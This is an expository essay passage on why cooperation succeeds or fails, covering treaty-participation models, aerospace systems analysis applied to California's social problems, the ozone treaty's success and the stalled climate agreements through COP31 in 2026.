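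The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that compliance with treaties is high because states are "avoiding deep cooperation". In their view, governments mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so the treaties need no enforcement. For example, a country whose coal plants are already closing can promise to cut its emissions by 5 percent and will almost certainly do so.

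The rate of compliance cannot settle this dispute, because it would be high whether governments respected treaties for their own sake or signed only easy ones. Researchers would need to estimate how much each treaty changed its members' behavior compared with what they would have done without it. Kennedy's 1963 remark that hostile nations keep only the obligations that suit them is closer to the view of Downs and his colleagues.

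Barrett thought that both sides had neglected the separate question of whether states join in the first place. International law obliges states to keep the treaties they have signed, but nothing obliges them to sign. To see how much this matters, he assumed that every member of a treaty complies perfectly and let each country decide whether to become a member. This version of the model produces the two-member and four-member treaties in the table, which the other countries stay out of even though no member cheats.

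Barrett also argued that a treaty able to keep its members from leaving has little need for separate rules against cheating. At worst, a cheating member behaves as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to stop it from leaving is also strong enough to stop it from cheating. This argument depends on everyone being able to see who is cheating. Barrett's model assumes they can, but in arms control, detecting cheating is often the hardest part.

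### Changing the incentives

If the threat to stop cooperating is too weak to hold a large treaty together, members can threaten to refuse trade with countries that stay out. They can withhold trade from one country without withholding it from all the others, which they can't do with a stable climate. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riding on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar club for the climate, whose members would give one another trade benefits that outsiders could not get. According to *Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, such measures can make each country want to take part once most others do.

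In the five-country example, when cooperating costs 4, a country that joins gets back 3 from its own effort, so staying out saves it 1. If the members can impose a penalty greater than 1 for staying out, every outsider does better to join, and each of the five ends up with 11. When cooperating costs 10, staying out saves 7, so the penalty has to be greater than 7. Cheaper technology therefore makes trade penalties more effective, even though it may shrink a treaty that has none. These calculations, which also follow from Barrett's formulas, leave out what a penalty costs the countries that impose it. A government that blocks imports raises prices for its own people and may provoke retaliation, so its threat may not be believable either.

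Many treaties also have a minimum-participation clause, so they take effect only after a certain number of countries have ratified them. In the example with a cost of 4, suppose the clause requires all five countries. Each then chooses between joining, which brings it 11, and blocking the treaty, which brings it nothing, so all five should join. But if one refuses, the other four have every reason to drop the clause and go ahead without it, because they would still get 8 each. The holdout would then get 12. Barrett noticed that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require. He took this as a sign that the clauses usually reassure countries that enough others will take part, and seldom force a reluctant country to join.

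The best evidence that people can cooperate without orders from above comes from groups much smaller than states. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems by rules they had made themselves. Barrett doubts that her findings extend to states, because these communities lived under governments that could step in. At Alanya, a Turkish coastal fishery Ostrom described, national law had already given the local cooperative authority over how the fishery was run.

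Experiments also suggest that enforcement matters even in small groups. *Learning from regulatory failure*, a 2024 study, tested one of Ostrom's principles by having groups manage a shared pool of resources. Almost all of the groups (96 percent) agreed on a plan for conserving it, but only about a third set up penalties for breaking the plan, although they could talk freely and had much less at stake than governments do. The groups with penalties conserved more, a median of about 398 tokens against 358. The estimate of this difference is imprecise, and these groups had chosen to have penalties, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

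Ostrom's followers favor many overlapping arrangements over a single grand treaty. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* supports this view with a model in which people cooperate more when they join several coalitions at once than when they join only one. Two countries that cannot agree on a world treaty might still agree on steel or methane. Barrett's model also supports small agreements, since two countries can always cooperate in it. Small agreements are still not enough when the benefit depends on a country that belongs to none of them.

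### Who gets what

The countries in Barrett's model are identical, though he acknowledges that real ones "most certainly are not". Differences can make cooperation easier. A large, rich country may gain so much from a public good that it provides much of it alone or pays poorer countries to help. In the model, no country has a reason to pay another.

Differences between countries also make agreement harder. If identical countries all cooperate, they bear the same costs and get the same benefits. When some are richer, more polluting or more vulnerable than others, they have to agree on how to divide the costs and benefits as well as overcome the temptation to free ride. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a 2026 review, makes this point about global health, where countries differ in money, power and control over the manufacture of medicines.

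Finus notes that nearly all the models also treat a country as a single player looking after its people's welfare. A model with one American player would leave out the opposition in Congress to Kennedy's proposal for a joint Moon flight.

Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that bargaining comes first in nearly every international agreement. There are always many ways to write a treaty on arms, trade or pollution. Governments must agree on one version before they can enforce it, and they may prefer different versions even if they would all rather have any of them than no treaty.

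Two countries that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose by cheating now, which makes the second step easier. In Fearon's example, neither side shoots down the other's spy satellites because the other would shoot back. Political scientists had generally concluded that states cooperate more readily when they expect to keep dealing with one another.

In Fearon's model, the same expectation can make the first step harder. In the road example, the near family wants to pay by distance and the far family wants equal shares. Suppose the choice makes a difference of $100 a year to each family, and another year of potholes would cost each of them $500. If the agreement will last one year, neither family gains by holding out. If it will set the shares for thirty years, the terms are worth $3,000 to each, and a family that expects the other to give in may decide to put up with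 the potholes. Similarly, a treaty is worth more to states if it will last, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms.

Governments in a negotiation have reasons to hide the worst terms they would accept, and neither side can check the other's limit. NASA's engineers could compare routes to the Moon by calculating weights, but nobody can calculate the lowest offer a government would accept. Negotiators who reveal their real limit can expect to get no more than that, so they bluff, and the talks drag on.

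Fearon thought that governments holding out for better terms might explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory, under which two powers that expected to face each other for a long time should have cooperated. His article assesses the evidence only briefly. Two governments that did not trust each other to keep an agreement would also go years without one, and there was plenty of distrust in the early Cold War.

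## Social problems and the attempt to solve them with aerospace methods

A national government can tax people against their will and punish those who break its rules, powers that nobody has over sovereign states. The United States government had both powers in the 1960s, and the country still had poor neighborhoods, bad schools and rising crime, so the lack of a higher authority cannot be the only reason social problems last.

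The economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) that politics mattered, but that part of the reason was a lack of know-how. For many of the ghetto's problems, he thought, nobody knew what would work, even if voters had been willing to pay for it. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) drew much the same contrast between doctors, who had learned to prevent or cure many once-fatal diseases, and educators, who had made little progress in how they taught children.

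### Why know-how advances unevenly

*On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002) tried to explain the contrast. It argued that people improve a practice quickly when they can try a variation, soon learn whether it is better, and repeat it elsewhere with the same result. Aircraft designers could test a wing in a wind tunnel without building the aircraft, and chemical engineers could try a process in a small pilot plant. Such trials also help a science develop around the practice, and engineers can then use that science to decide what to try next.

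Good trials can produce progress even when nobody understands why a treatment works. Lime juice prevented scurvy among sailors long before anyone had heard of vitamins. It is a definite substance, so a captain who told his crew to drink it could expect them to do it correctly.

Teaching has no such substance. When a method succeeds in an experimental school, researchers often cannot tell exactly which of the teacher's actions mattered. The next class has different children, whose learning is affected by their classmates and their lives at home. Lasting results may take years to appear. Nelson observed that methods that worked in one school had repeatedly been hard to reproduce in others.

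He also distinguished physical technologies from social ones. A physical technology is like a recipe that sets out which materials to use and what to do with them. A social technology is a way of dividing work among people and coordinating what they do. A heart operation needs both, because the anesthesiologist's drugs and instruments are useless unless the team acts together. Teaching, business management and crime prevention depend much more on social technologies, which are harder to describe precisely and therefore harder to test.

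Factory owners got around this difficulty by replacing social technologies with physical ones, as when a machine sets the pace of work instead of a foreman. Schools could do some of this with computer instruction. They could go further by drugging disruptive children, and the state could jail the parents of truants. Nelson thought most people would not want to go far in this direction. If he is right, schools improve slowly partly because people don't want to control children the way factories control production.

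Nelson called his account preliminary, and most of his evidence consists of contrasting examples. One of these, breast cancer treatment, does not fit the division between physical and social technologies. The treatments are largely physical, but doctors argued about them for decades because they could not get clear evidence of which worked best. This suggests that clear results matter more than whether a technology is physical. Nelson also accepted that money explains some of the differences, since drug companies neglect tropical diseases whose sufferers are poor. He did not think money explained most of the differences, because many wants go unmet even though anyone who met them would make a fortune.

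His account is mainly about people who do not know how to get what they want, and less about people who want different things. If researchers found a much better way to teach reading, parents could still fight over which schools got the best teachers.

### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at the University of California, Berkeley, paid more attention to such fights. In 1973 they published *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, which contrasted "tame" problems with "wicked" ones. A chess puzzle is tame, because everyone agrees what the puzzle is and can tell when someone has solved it. By "wicked" they meant that a problem was tricky, not that it was immoral. They listed ten features of such problems, and four of them matter most when people disagree about who should gain and who should lose:

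- Nobody can give a neutral description of the problem. Someone who describes poverty as a lack of jobs has already started to choose a remedy, and someone who describes it as a lack of money has started to choose another.
- The work has no natural end. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
- Solutions are better or worse instead of true or false, and people judge them by their own interests and values.
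- Every attempt has lasting effects. A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then put the old neighborhood back.

Rittel and Webber thought their profession had become unpopular partly because it had dealt with the tamer problems. Cities had paved their streets and piped clean water into nearly every building, so the public now judged planners on the harder problems that remained.

Tame and wicked problems are less separate than the names suggest. Whether to go to the Moon was a wicked problem, because Americans disagreed about whether it was worth the money and no calculation could settle the question. Kennedy and Congress settled it politically, which left the engineers with a tame problem. Rittel and Webber also gave no way to measure how wicked a problem is, so an official can call a problem wicked as an excuse for not trying to solve it.

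### California's four contracts

Ida Hoos, who worked at the same university, had reached several of these conclusions earlier by watching aerospace companies work on social problems. In 1964 Governor Edmund Brown of California expected cuts in defense spending, which paid for many of the state's engineering jobs. According to Hoos, he also wanted to improve his image before an election. He decided to hire aerospace companies to apply systems analysis to the state's problems, and suggested that the know-how that would put a man on the Moon might also help fathers get to work on time.

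The state awarded four contracts of about $100,000 each. Space-General studied crime, Lockheed studied the handling of government information, Aerojet-General studied waste, and North American Aviation studied transportation. The crime team had six months. The state later added a nine-month study of welfare.

*A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (Hoos, 1967), based on research that NASA helped to fund, examined aerospace companies' attempts to solve such problems. The companies filled much of their proposals with their work on spacecraft such as Mercury and Gemini, but Hoos saw no evidence that they always chose staff for outstanding qualifications. On one five-man team, she wrote, a member might become the "demography specialist" when he had at best taken the subject as an undergraduate minor. The studies varied a lot in quality. Some teams had some relevant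 experience, such as sanitary engineers studying waste or highway engineers studying transportation, but teams without it were liable to repeat ideas that specialists had already disproved.

A company could fulfill its contract by delivering a report on time. A rocket had to pass its tests to satisfy the customer, but the state had no comparable test for a report on crime. The companies cited the studies as proof of their ability when they bid for later work. Some officials told Hoos privately that they were relieved if the analysts had not hurt their agencies too badly. She also noticed that even a bad study was useful to politicians, because they could not easily be accused of delay once they had called in outside experts.

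Hoos's 1968 attack on the method drew on this experience. She argued that social problems have no agreed objective, no end point and no rule for who should pay. An engineer on the crime study pointed out that people would have to put a price on their values and fight to have them included in the system. If the objective were only to detect as much crime as possible, the best design might put everyone under electronic surveillance. Analysts also had to choose where their analysis would begin and end, and she found that the choice usually reflected how much money the government had for the study.

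Suppose a new freeway would save commuters $10 million worth of time and cost the people living beside it $6 million in noise and lost parkland. A computer can calculate a net gain of $4 million, but without a rule about who pays, it cannot determine whether the commuters are entitled to impose the $6 million cost or owe the residents compensation. Hoos argued that deciding whose costs to weigh against whose benefits is a matter of interpretation, and that an analyst who makes this decision without disclosing it has made a political choice.

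Military analysts sometimes lacked clear objectives too. Hoos cites Charles Hitch, a founder of systems analysis, who wrote that the RAND Corporation had never been able to define satisfactory objectives at the start of a major study. But RAND was a research organization that worked mainly for the Air Force, and once its analysts had laid out the choices, a general or a secretary of defense could pick one. In welfare policy, taxpayers and recipients could both keep fighting the choice through the legislature.

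Hoos's evidence cannot show how much of the fault lay with the method and how much with the people using it. She relied on her own observations and did not score the reports or compare them with studies by other experts. She conceded that California's experience might turn out to be a case of "poor workmanship" and recommended that future teams include social scientists.

Similar efforts elsewhere in the country also faded. *How Cold War military analysis and New Deal resource analysis shaped cities* (Dizikes, 2015) describes the historian Jennifer Light's research on how defense analysts moved into city planning. RAND researchers feared budget cuts after Vietnam and Apollo, and city governments were eager for help, but most of the projects had stalled by the mid-1970s. Light gives the example of demolishing housing, which may or may not bring economic growth but will certainly meet fierce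 resistance from residents.

### From Abernathy's request to the Four Cities Program

Ralph Abernathy asked NASA for this kind of help when he met Thomas Paine on the eve of the Apollo 11 launch. He told reporters that he had not come to protest the launch. According to *Grounding the Space Race* (2018), he wanted NASA's scientists "to tackle problems we face in society". Paine doubted that NASA could do much about hunger right away. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he said NASA would not launch Apollo 11 if holding back would solve the problems Abernathy raised.

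Paine's answer dealt with the money, but Abernathy had also asked for the scientists. Two years later, NASA helped send aerospace professionals to four California cities through the Four Cities Program, which began in June 1971, when the industry was short of work. The National Science Foundation paid the four advisers' salaries, and NASA paid its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) to manage the program. Each adviser worked on a city manager's staff and could call on his company for technical help.

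| City | Company | Main projects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaheim | Northrop | Cable television; infrared viewer for firefighters | A franchise with room for two-way services; the city bought one viewer |
| Fresno | TRW, then La Jolla Research | Recovering useful materials from waste; a citizens' network on the environment | The county took over the waste study; the network advised city managers |
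| Pasadena | Space-General | Management by objectives, in which each department sets goals and dates | Departments wrote goals and plans |
| San Jose | Lockheed | A method for ranking city projects; an information system | The city dropped the ranking method and continued the information system |

The table comes from GAO (1975), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, and from JPL's first annual report, Ervin and Blomayer (1972), *A Pilot Demonstration Project of Technology Application from the Aerospace Industry*. The advisers also took on many smaller jobs. In San Jose, one was to work out when the police department should replace its cars. A mathematical model showed that a proposed new policy would cost over $60,000 a year more than the existing one. The model worked well on this question because cars have known costs and nobody in the city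 stood to gain from spending more on them.

San Jose tried to rank its projects without depending too much on subjective judgments, but the attempt failed. The city's adviser found one promising method in the literature, but its inventors had not developed it far enough for practical use. A better method might have helped the city compare the costs of a park and a sewer, but residents would still have had to decide how much they cared about each.

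The Pasadena police wanted a helicopter landing site inside the city. JPL engineers measured the noise and suggested that it would not greatly exceed that of a freeway planned for the same place. Residents still opposed the site and delayed it considerably. Faster police helicopters would benefit the whole city, but the neighbors would hear most of the noise, and measuring it accurately did not compensate them. Anaheim's adviser worked on a plan to link police, fire and disaster communications. The plan was technically feasible, but the city ended the project when its fire department chose to join a regional system with other cities' fire departments.

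GAO concluded that the program had generally met its objectives, but these were modest, such as finding out whether aerospace professionals could contribute to a city and exposing its staff to the systems approach. JPL had based its evaluation mainly on answers from the participating cities, companies and advisers, who had reasons to judge the program favorably. GAO relied on the same answers and added some interviews. Participants said that the cities had become more open to new ideas, but nobody had measured the staff's attitudes at the start.

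The participants' willingness to pay is better evidence. After two years the cities would not take over the full cost, although each agreed to contribute $7,500. The companies had gained no tangible business, and TRW had left after the first year. The program continued in a larger form, with about $700,000 for 1974–75, of which the cities provided $52,500 in cash and about $300,000 in services. The cities apparently thought the advisers were worth having at a subsidized price.

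### What carried over

Some aerospace methods did spread. Milliken (1969), in *Management Contributions of Space Technology*, collected examples for a NASA-sponsored research project. Engineers on missile programs developed PERT, a way of charting which tasks have to finish before others can start. The mathematician George Dantzig was working on an aerospace planning problem when he invented the simplex method, which finds the best way to divide limited resources among many uses. A chemical manufacturer and an oil company adopted a statistical model, developed with NASA's support, for predicting how many staff they would need. Milliken warned that he had not yet traced the connection in every case, so some of his examples might be independent inventions.

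These methods worked best for an organization that already knew what it wanted. An oil company's managers may disagree about how many chemists to hire, but their boss can settle it. Governments adopted program budgeting, which ties spending to stated goals, much more slowly. The federal government was extending it beyond defense, and New York State had begun in 1965, but Milliken found little progress in other states and cities. Budgets there divide money among competing groups, and stating goals more clearly can make the competition more open without ending it.

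Aerospace companies had a poor record outside their own industry, even when politics played no part. *Diversification Into Civilian Public Sector Markets* (Weidenbaum, 1969) lists the products that aircraft makers tried to sell after the Second World War, including aluminum canoes, artificial hands and stainless steel coffins. They abandoned or sold most of these ventures. From 1960 to 1968, business outside aerospace never made up more than 11 percent of the industry's sales. One executive told an interviewer that his company "doesn't know how to cut corners well enough" to compete in ordinary markets. But when NASA wanted spacecraft, the companies adapted quickly, and the share of their sales going to NASA and other civilian agencies rose from 2 percent in 1960 to 22 percent in 1965.

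The aerospace companies' failure to sell canoes had nothing to do with conflicts of interest, since people can buy a canoe without a city council's approval. The companies were good at building advanced machines for one rich customer who could say exactly what it wanted. That may also explain some of the disappointment in California, where a different kind of organization might have served the cities better.

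### Did anyone pay for solutions?

These experiments were also tiny. The federal government spent $483,700 on the first two years of the Four Cities Program, while Apollo cost at least 40,000 times as much. California paid for studies but not the programs they recommended. A six-month, $100,000 study would not have put anyone on the Moon, so it is unsurprising that these efforts did not solve social problems.

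The companies told JPL that they could have developed devices to read utility meters remotely and monitor reservoir levels, but would not do so without a ready market. Each city bought too little to justify the research. City officials were also cautious because a failed experiment could hurt them at the next election. GAO described a paradox in which cities wanted proof of benefits before they spent money, but nobody could provide that proof until they spent it. More federal money could probably have solved this problem, but it would have done less for Pasadena's helicopter dispute unless some of it had gone to the neighbors.

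The fall in old-age poverty in the United States shows what money can do when the problem is a lack of money. According to the Census Bureau, 35 percent of Americans aged 65 or over were poor in 1959, 25 percent in 1969, the year of the Moon landing, 15 percent in 1974 and about 10 percent in 1995. The biggest policy change was to Social Security, the federal pension system. Between 1970 and 1972 Congress raised benefits by 15, 10 and then 20 percent, much faster than prices rose. The economists Gary Engelhardt and Jonathan Gruber estimated in 2004 that the growth of benefits could explain the entire fall in old-age poverty between 1967 and 2000.

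Reducing poverty among the old was a distributive problem, since workers paid the taxes that went to the retired. It had several features of what Rittel and Webber called wicked problems, because people disagreed about what caused poverty and what the old deserved. The government still reduced this poverty sharply, without a new invention or a theory of why people are poor. It already had a payroll tax and a list of pensioners with addresses. Most workers also expected to collect a pension themselves, so they had less reason to resist than people who pay for a benefit they will never receive.

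Children did not do as well. Their poverty rate rose from 14 percent in 1969 to 15 percent in 1974. President Nixon had proposed a guaranteed minimum income for families with children in 1969, and the House of Representatives passed versions of it twice, but the Senate never did. Some senators thought it too generous and others too small, and they disagreed about how strictly to require parents to work. In October 1972 Congress dropped the guarantee for families and enacted one for people who were old, blind or disabled.

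The government could have mailed checks to poor families as easily as to the old, so a lack of know-how does not explain why it treated the two groups differently. Nelson's explanation fits schools better, because teachers do not learn how to reach a child who is falling behind just by getting a larger budget. Getting money to poor families requires enough votes in Congress rather than new knowledge.

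## Climate agreements and the ozone treaty

In 1987 governments signed a treaty in Montreal to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, and countries have since almost stopped using those chemicals. In 1992 governments signed a treaty to limit climate change, but the world's yearly greenhouse gas emissions have risen by more than half since then.

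The ozone treaty and the climate agreements both deal with gases that spread around the whole planet whoever releases them, and largely the same governments negotiated the agreements. A general human talent for cooperation, or lack of it, therefore cannot explain why the ozone treaty did so much better.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators, propelled the contents of spray cans and cleaned circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift upward, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

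Rich countries had a great deal to gain from protecting the ozone layer. American government analysts estimated that the cuts agreed in Montreal would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from cancer deaths avoided up to 2165. If the United States made the cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. Nobody can predict cancers 180 years ahead with much accuracy, but even if the $1.4 trillion estimate was fifty times too high, the benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the cost. In Barrett's model, a country in this position cooperates without needing a treaty.

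Substitutes were also feasible. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had looked for alternatives in the 1970s and stopped around 1980. The alternatives would have cost more than CFCs, and no law seemed likely to make anyone buy them. In 1986 the company announced its support for an international limit and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if governments restricted CFCs. Engineers finished developing the substitutes after the treaty had guaranteed a market for them.

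Poor countries had less reason to join. They had released few CFCs, skin cancer is rarer among people with dark skin, and their people wanted cheap refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. It also required members to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. Barrett credits the threat of these trade bans with deterring free riders, but China and India had known about it since 1987 and still stayed out.

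China joined the ozone treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries offered to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The Multilateral Fund, which governments set up for this purpose in 1990, was to have $160 million for its first three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined. The timing suggests that the money mattered, although the treaty's trade restrictions also gave both countries a reason to join. At a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office.

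The first version of the treaty only required its parties to halve their use of CFCs. They later agreed to end that use and added other chemicals to the treaty. By 2026 they had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives dates for the ozone layer's return to 1980 levels: about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 edition of a scientific assessment that the organization sponsors with the UN Environment Programme every four years. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year.

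A single year can look worse than the trend. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been as plentiful as in 2000.

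The treaty depends on members reporting honestly. In 2018, scientists measuring the air found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising, although every country was supposed to have stopped making it by 2010. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions had fallen back by 2019. In Kigali, the parties discussed a similar gap between reported and measured emissions of another gas, HFC-23. They encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

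The ozone treaty still allows factories to use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, and this use is causing more damage than expected. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate the resulting emissions at about 3.6 percent of production, compared with the usual assumption of 0.5 percent. At that rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could take about seven years longer to recover.

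In 2016 the parties amended the treaty to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Nearly all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The US Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022.

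The ozone treaty's limits on HFCs are effectively a climate agreement, so governments can cooperate on a greenhouse gas when fairly few companies make it and those companies have substitutes to sell. Carbon dioxide, however, comes from almost every power station, car and steel mill that burns fossil fuel.

### Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, did, but only for industrialized countries, including Russia and much of Eastern Europe. Together they promised to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets.

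The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 that the country should not sign a treaty that left out developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. President Bill Clinton's government signed Kyoto but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the two treaties in 2007, citing estimates that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Economists have since raised their estimates of climate damage, and the $12 billion excludes benefits to other countries. But even if the American benefit had been ten times larger, the cost to the United States would have exceeded it.

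Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent. But a country could escape this penalty by leaving or by refusing a target for the next period. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. In December 2011 Canada announced that it would withdraw. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in would have meant spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on other countries' emission credits.

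All the countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period to the end complied, although nine of them needed credits, according to a review published in 2016. Many had easy targets. Russia had promised only to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already collapsed along with Soviet industry. This fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues that compliance is high when treaties require little. Governments agreed on a second period to 2020 with fewer countries, but it did not enter into force until December 31, 2020, the day it ended.

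In December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would cover all countries. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the text of a short accord on the last day. Several countries, including Sudan, Venezuela and Bolivia, objected, so the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it. Countries then submitted pledges they had chosen themselves.

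The Paris Agreement of December 2015 aims to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. It relies on targets that countries set for themselves, called nationally determined contributions. Each country must submit a new target every five years but is not obliged to meet it, and the agreement forbids its compliance committee from punishing countries.

American negotiators insisted on this feature. On the last afternoon, they noticed that the final text said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. That would have created a new legal duty, and President Barack Obama would probably have needed the Senate's consent to accept it. The organizers changed the word to "should" and presented the change as a technical correction.

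The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Donald Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That same month, he ordered the government to leave the 1992 UN climate convention. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect one year after formal notice.

The Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists, tracks the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement. These are its rounded figures for the year of each agreement.

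| Year | Agreement | Carbon dioxide (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Kyoto | 24 |
| 2009 | Copenhagen | 32 |
| 2015 | Paris | 35 |
| 2025 | none | 38 |

UNEP found that total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as the year before. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year from 2016. At the earlier rate, they would now be about 5 billion tonnes higher. Growth slowed at about the time of the Paris Agreement, but the pandemic, slower growth in China's heavy industry and cheaper clean energy came in the same years.

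UNEP now considers warming past 1.5°C unavoidable. Its most ambitious scenario for returning below that level by 2100 requires emissions to fall 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. Current pledges, if every country kept them, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent. Policies already in place would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and the pledges to 2.6°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

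### Who should pay

The 1992 convention gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities" without specifying how much those responsibilities differ. The fossil carbon dioxide figures below are approximate.

| | Share of all emissions since 1850 | Share of emissions today | Tonnes per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 13% | 14 |
| European Union | 17% | 6% | 5.5 |
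| China | 15% | 32% | 8.5 |
| India | 4% | 8% | 2 |

Indian negotiators can cite the first and third columns and ask why a country that did so little to cause the problem should pay for it, while American senators can cite the second and ask why the United States should close factories as China builds them. Like the two families on the private road, the two sides could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which column to use when dividing the cost.

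Countries fight most regularly over climate finance, the money rich countries provide to help poorer ones cut emissions and prepare for a hotter climate. In 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count they reached that sum in 2022, and about two-thirds of the public money was loans. In 2024 they promised $300 billion a year by 2035. An Indian delegate called the result "an optical illusion", and developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year.

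The difference in the sums involved helps to explain why money secured agreement on ozone but has not done so on climate. The ozone fund will have about $230 million a year to spend in 2027–2029. At COP31, the latest climate conference, governments were considering a target of $120 billion a year just for adapting to climate change, about 500 times as much.

COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, ended on November 22, 2026, two days late, without an overall political agreement. Turkey and Australia, which presided, had proposed an "Antalya pact", but according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours. The proposed pact had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Many developing countries criticized the lack of progress on finance, and the conference left the $120 billion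 target undecided.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blamed the EU. They wrote that European negotiators threatened to walk out unless the text called for a "transition away from fossil fuels", while many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on money. Their publisher, Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries, and they give less weight to the vulnerable countries that also opposed the text. But their account does show why money and fossil fuel commitments are hard to separate, since a government that expects little money has less reason to promise to give up coal or oil.

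Governments did agree on 36 narrower items, according to *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* in Hürriyet Daily News. About 80 countries also signed a voluntary pledge for electricity to supply 35 percent of final energy use by 2035.

The rules of the climate talks also make a broad deal harder. Parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a few countries can block a text. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all of them. In practice, though, they have decided by consensus too.

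### How solar power became cheap

While the talks dragged on, clean energy became much cheaper. The table shows world averages from the International Renewable Energy Agency, in 2024 dollars.

| | 2010 | 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from new solar farms, per kilowatt-hour | 41.7 cents | 4.3 cents | 90% |
| Electricity from new onshore wind farms, per kilowatt-hour | 11.3 cents | 3.4 cents | 70% |
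| Large batteries, per kilowatt-hour of storage | $2,571 | $192 | 93% |

Engineers at Bell Labs made the first practical solar cell in 1954. Early cells were so expensive that spacecraft were among the few machines that used them, and the American satellite Vanguard 1 carried some into orbit in 1958. The cells could become cheap enough for ordinary power stations only if customers on the ground bought them while they were still expensive, so that manufacturers could build larger factories and learn from making more.

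Governments created the demand for solar panels. Germany passed a law in 2000 that required grid companies to buy solar power for twenty years at a fixed price, at first about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. Households and businesses covered the cost through their electricity bills. Japan, Spain, California and others ran their own subsidies. Chinese companies, helped by cheap loans from state banks, built enormous factories, at first mainly to sell to Europe.

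The MIT researchers Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik studied why solar panels became 97 percent cheaper between 1980 and 2012. In 2018 they attributed about 60 percent of the fall to private research, larger factories and experience in production, all of which grew with sales, and concluded that policies to build up the market had been central. Publicly funded research accounted for another large part of the fall.

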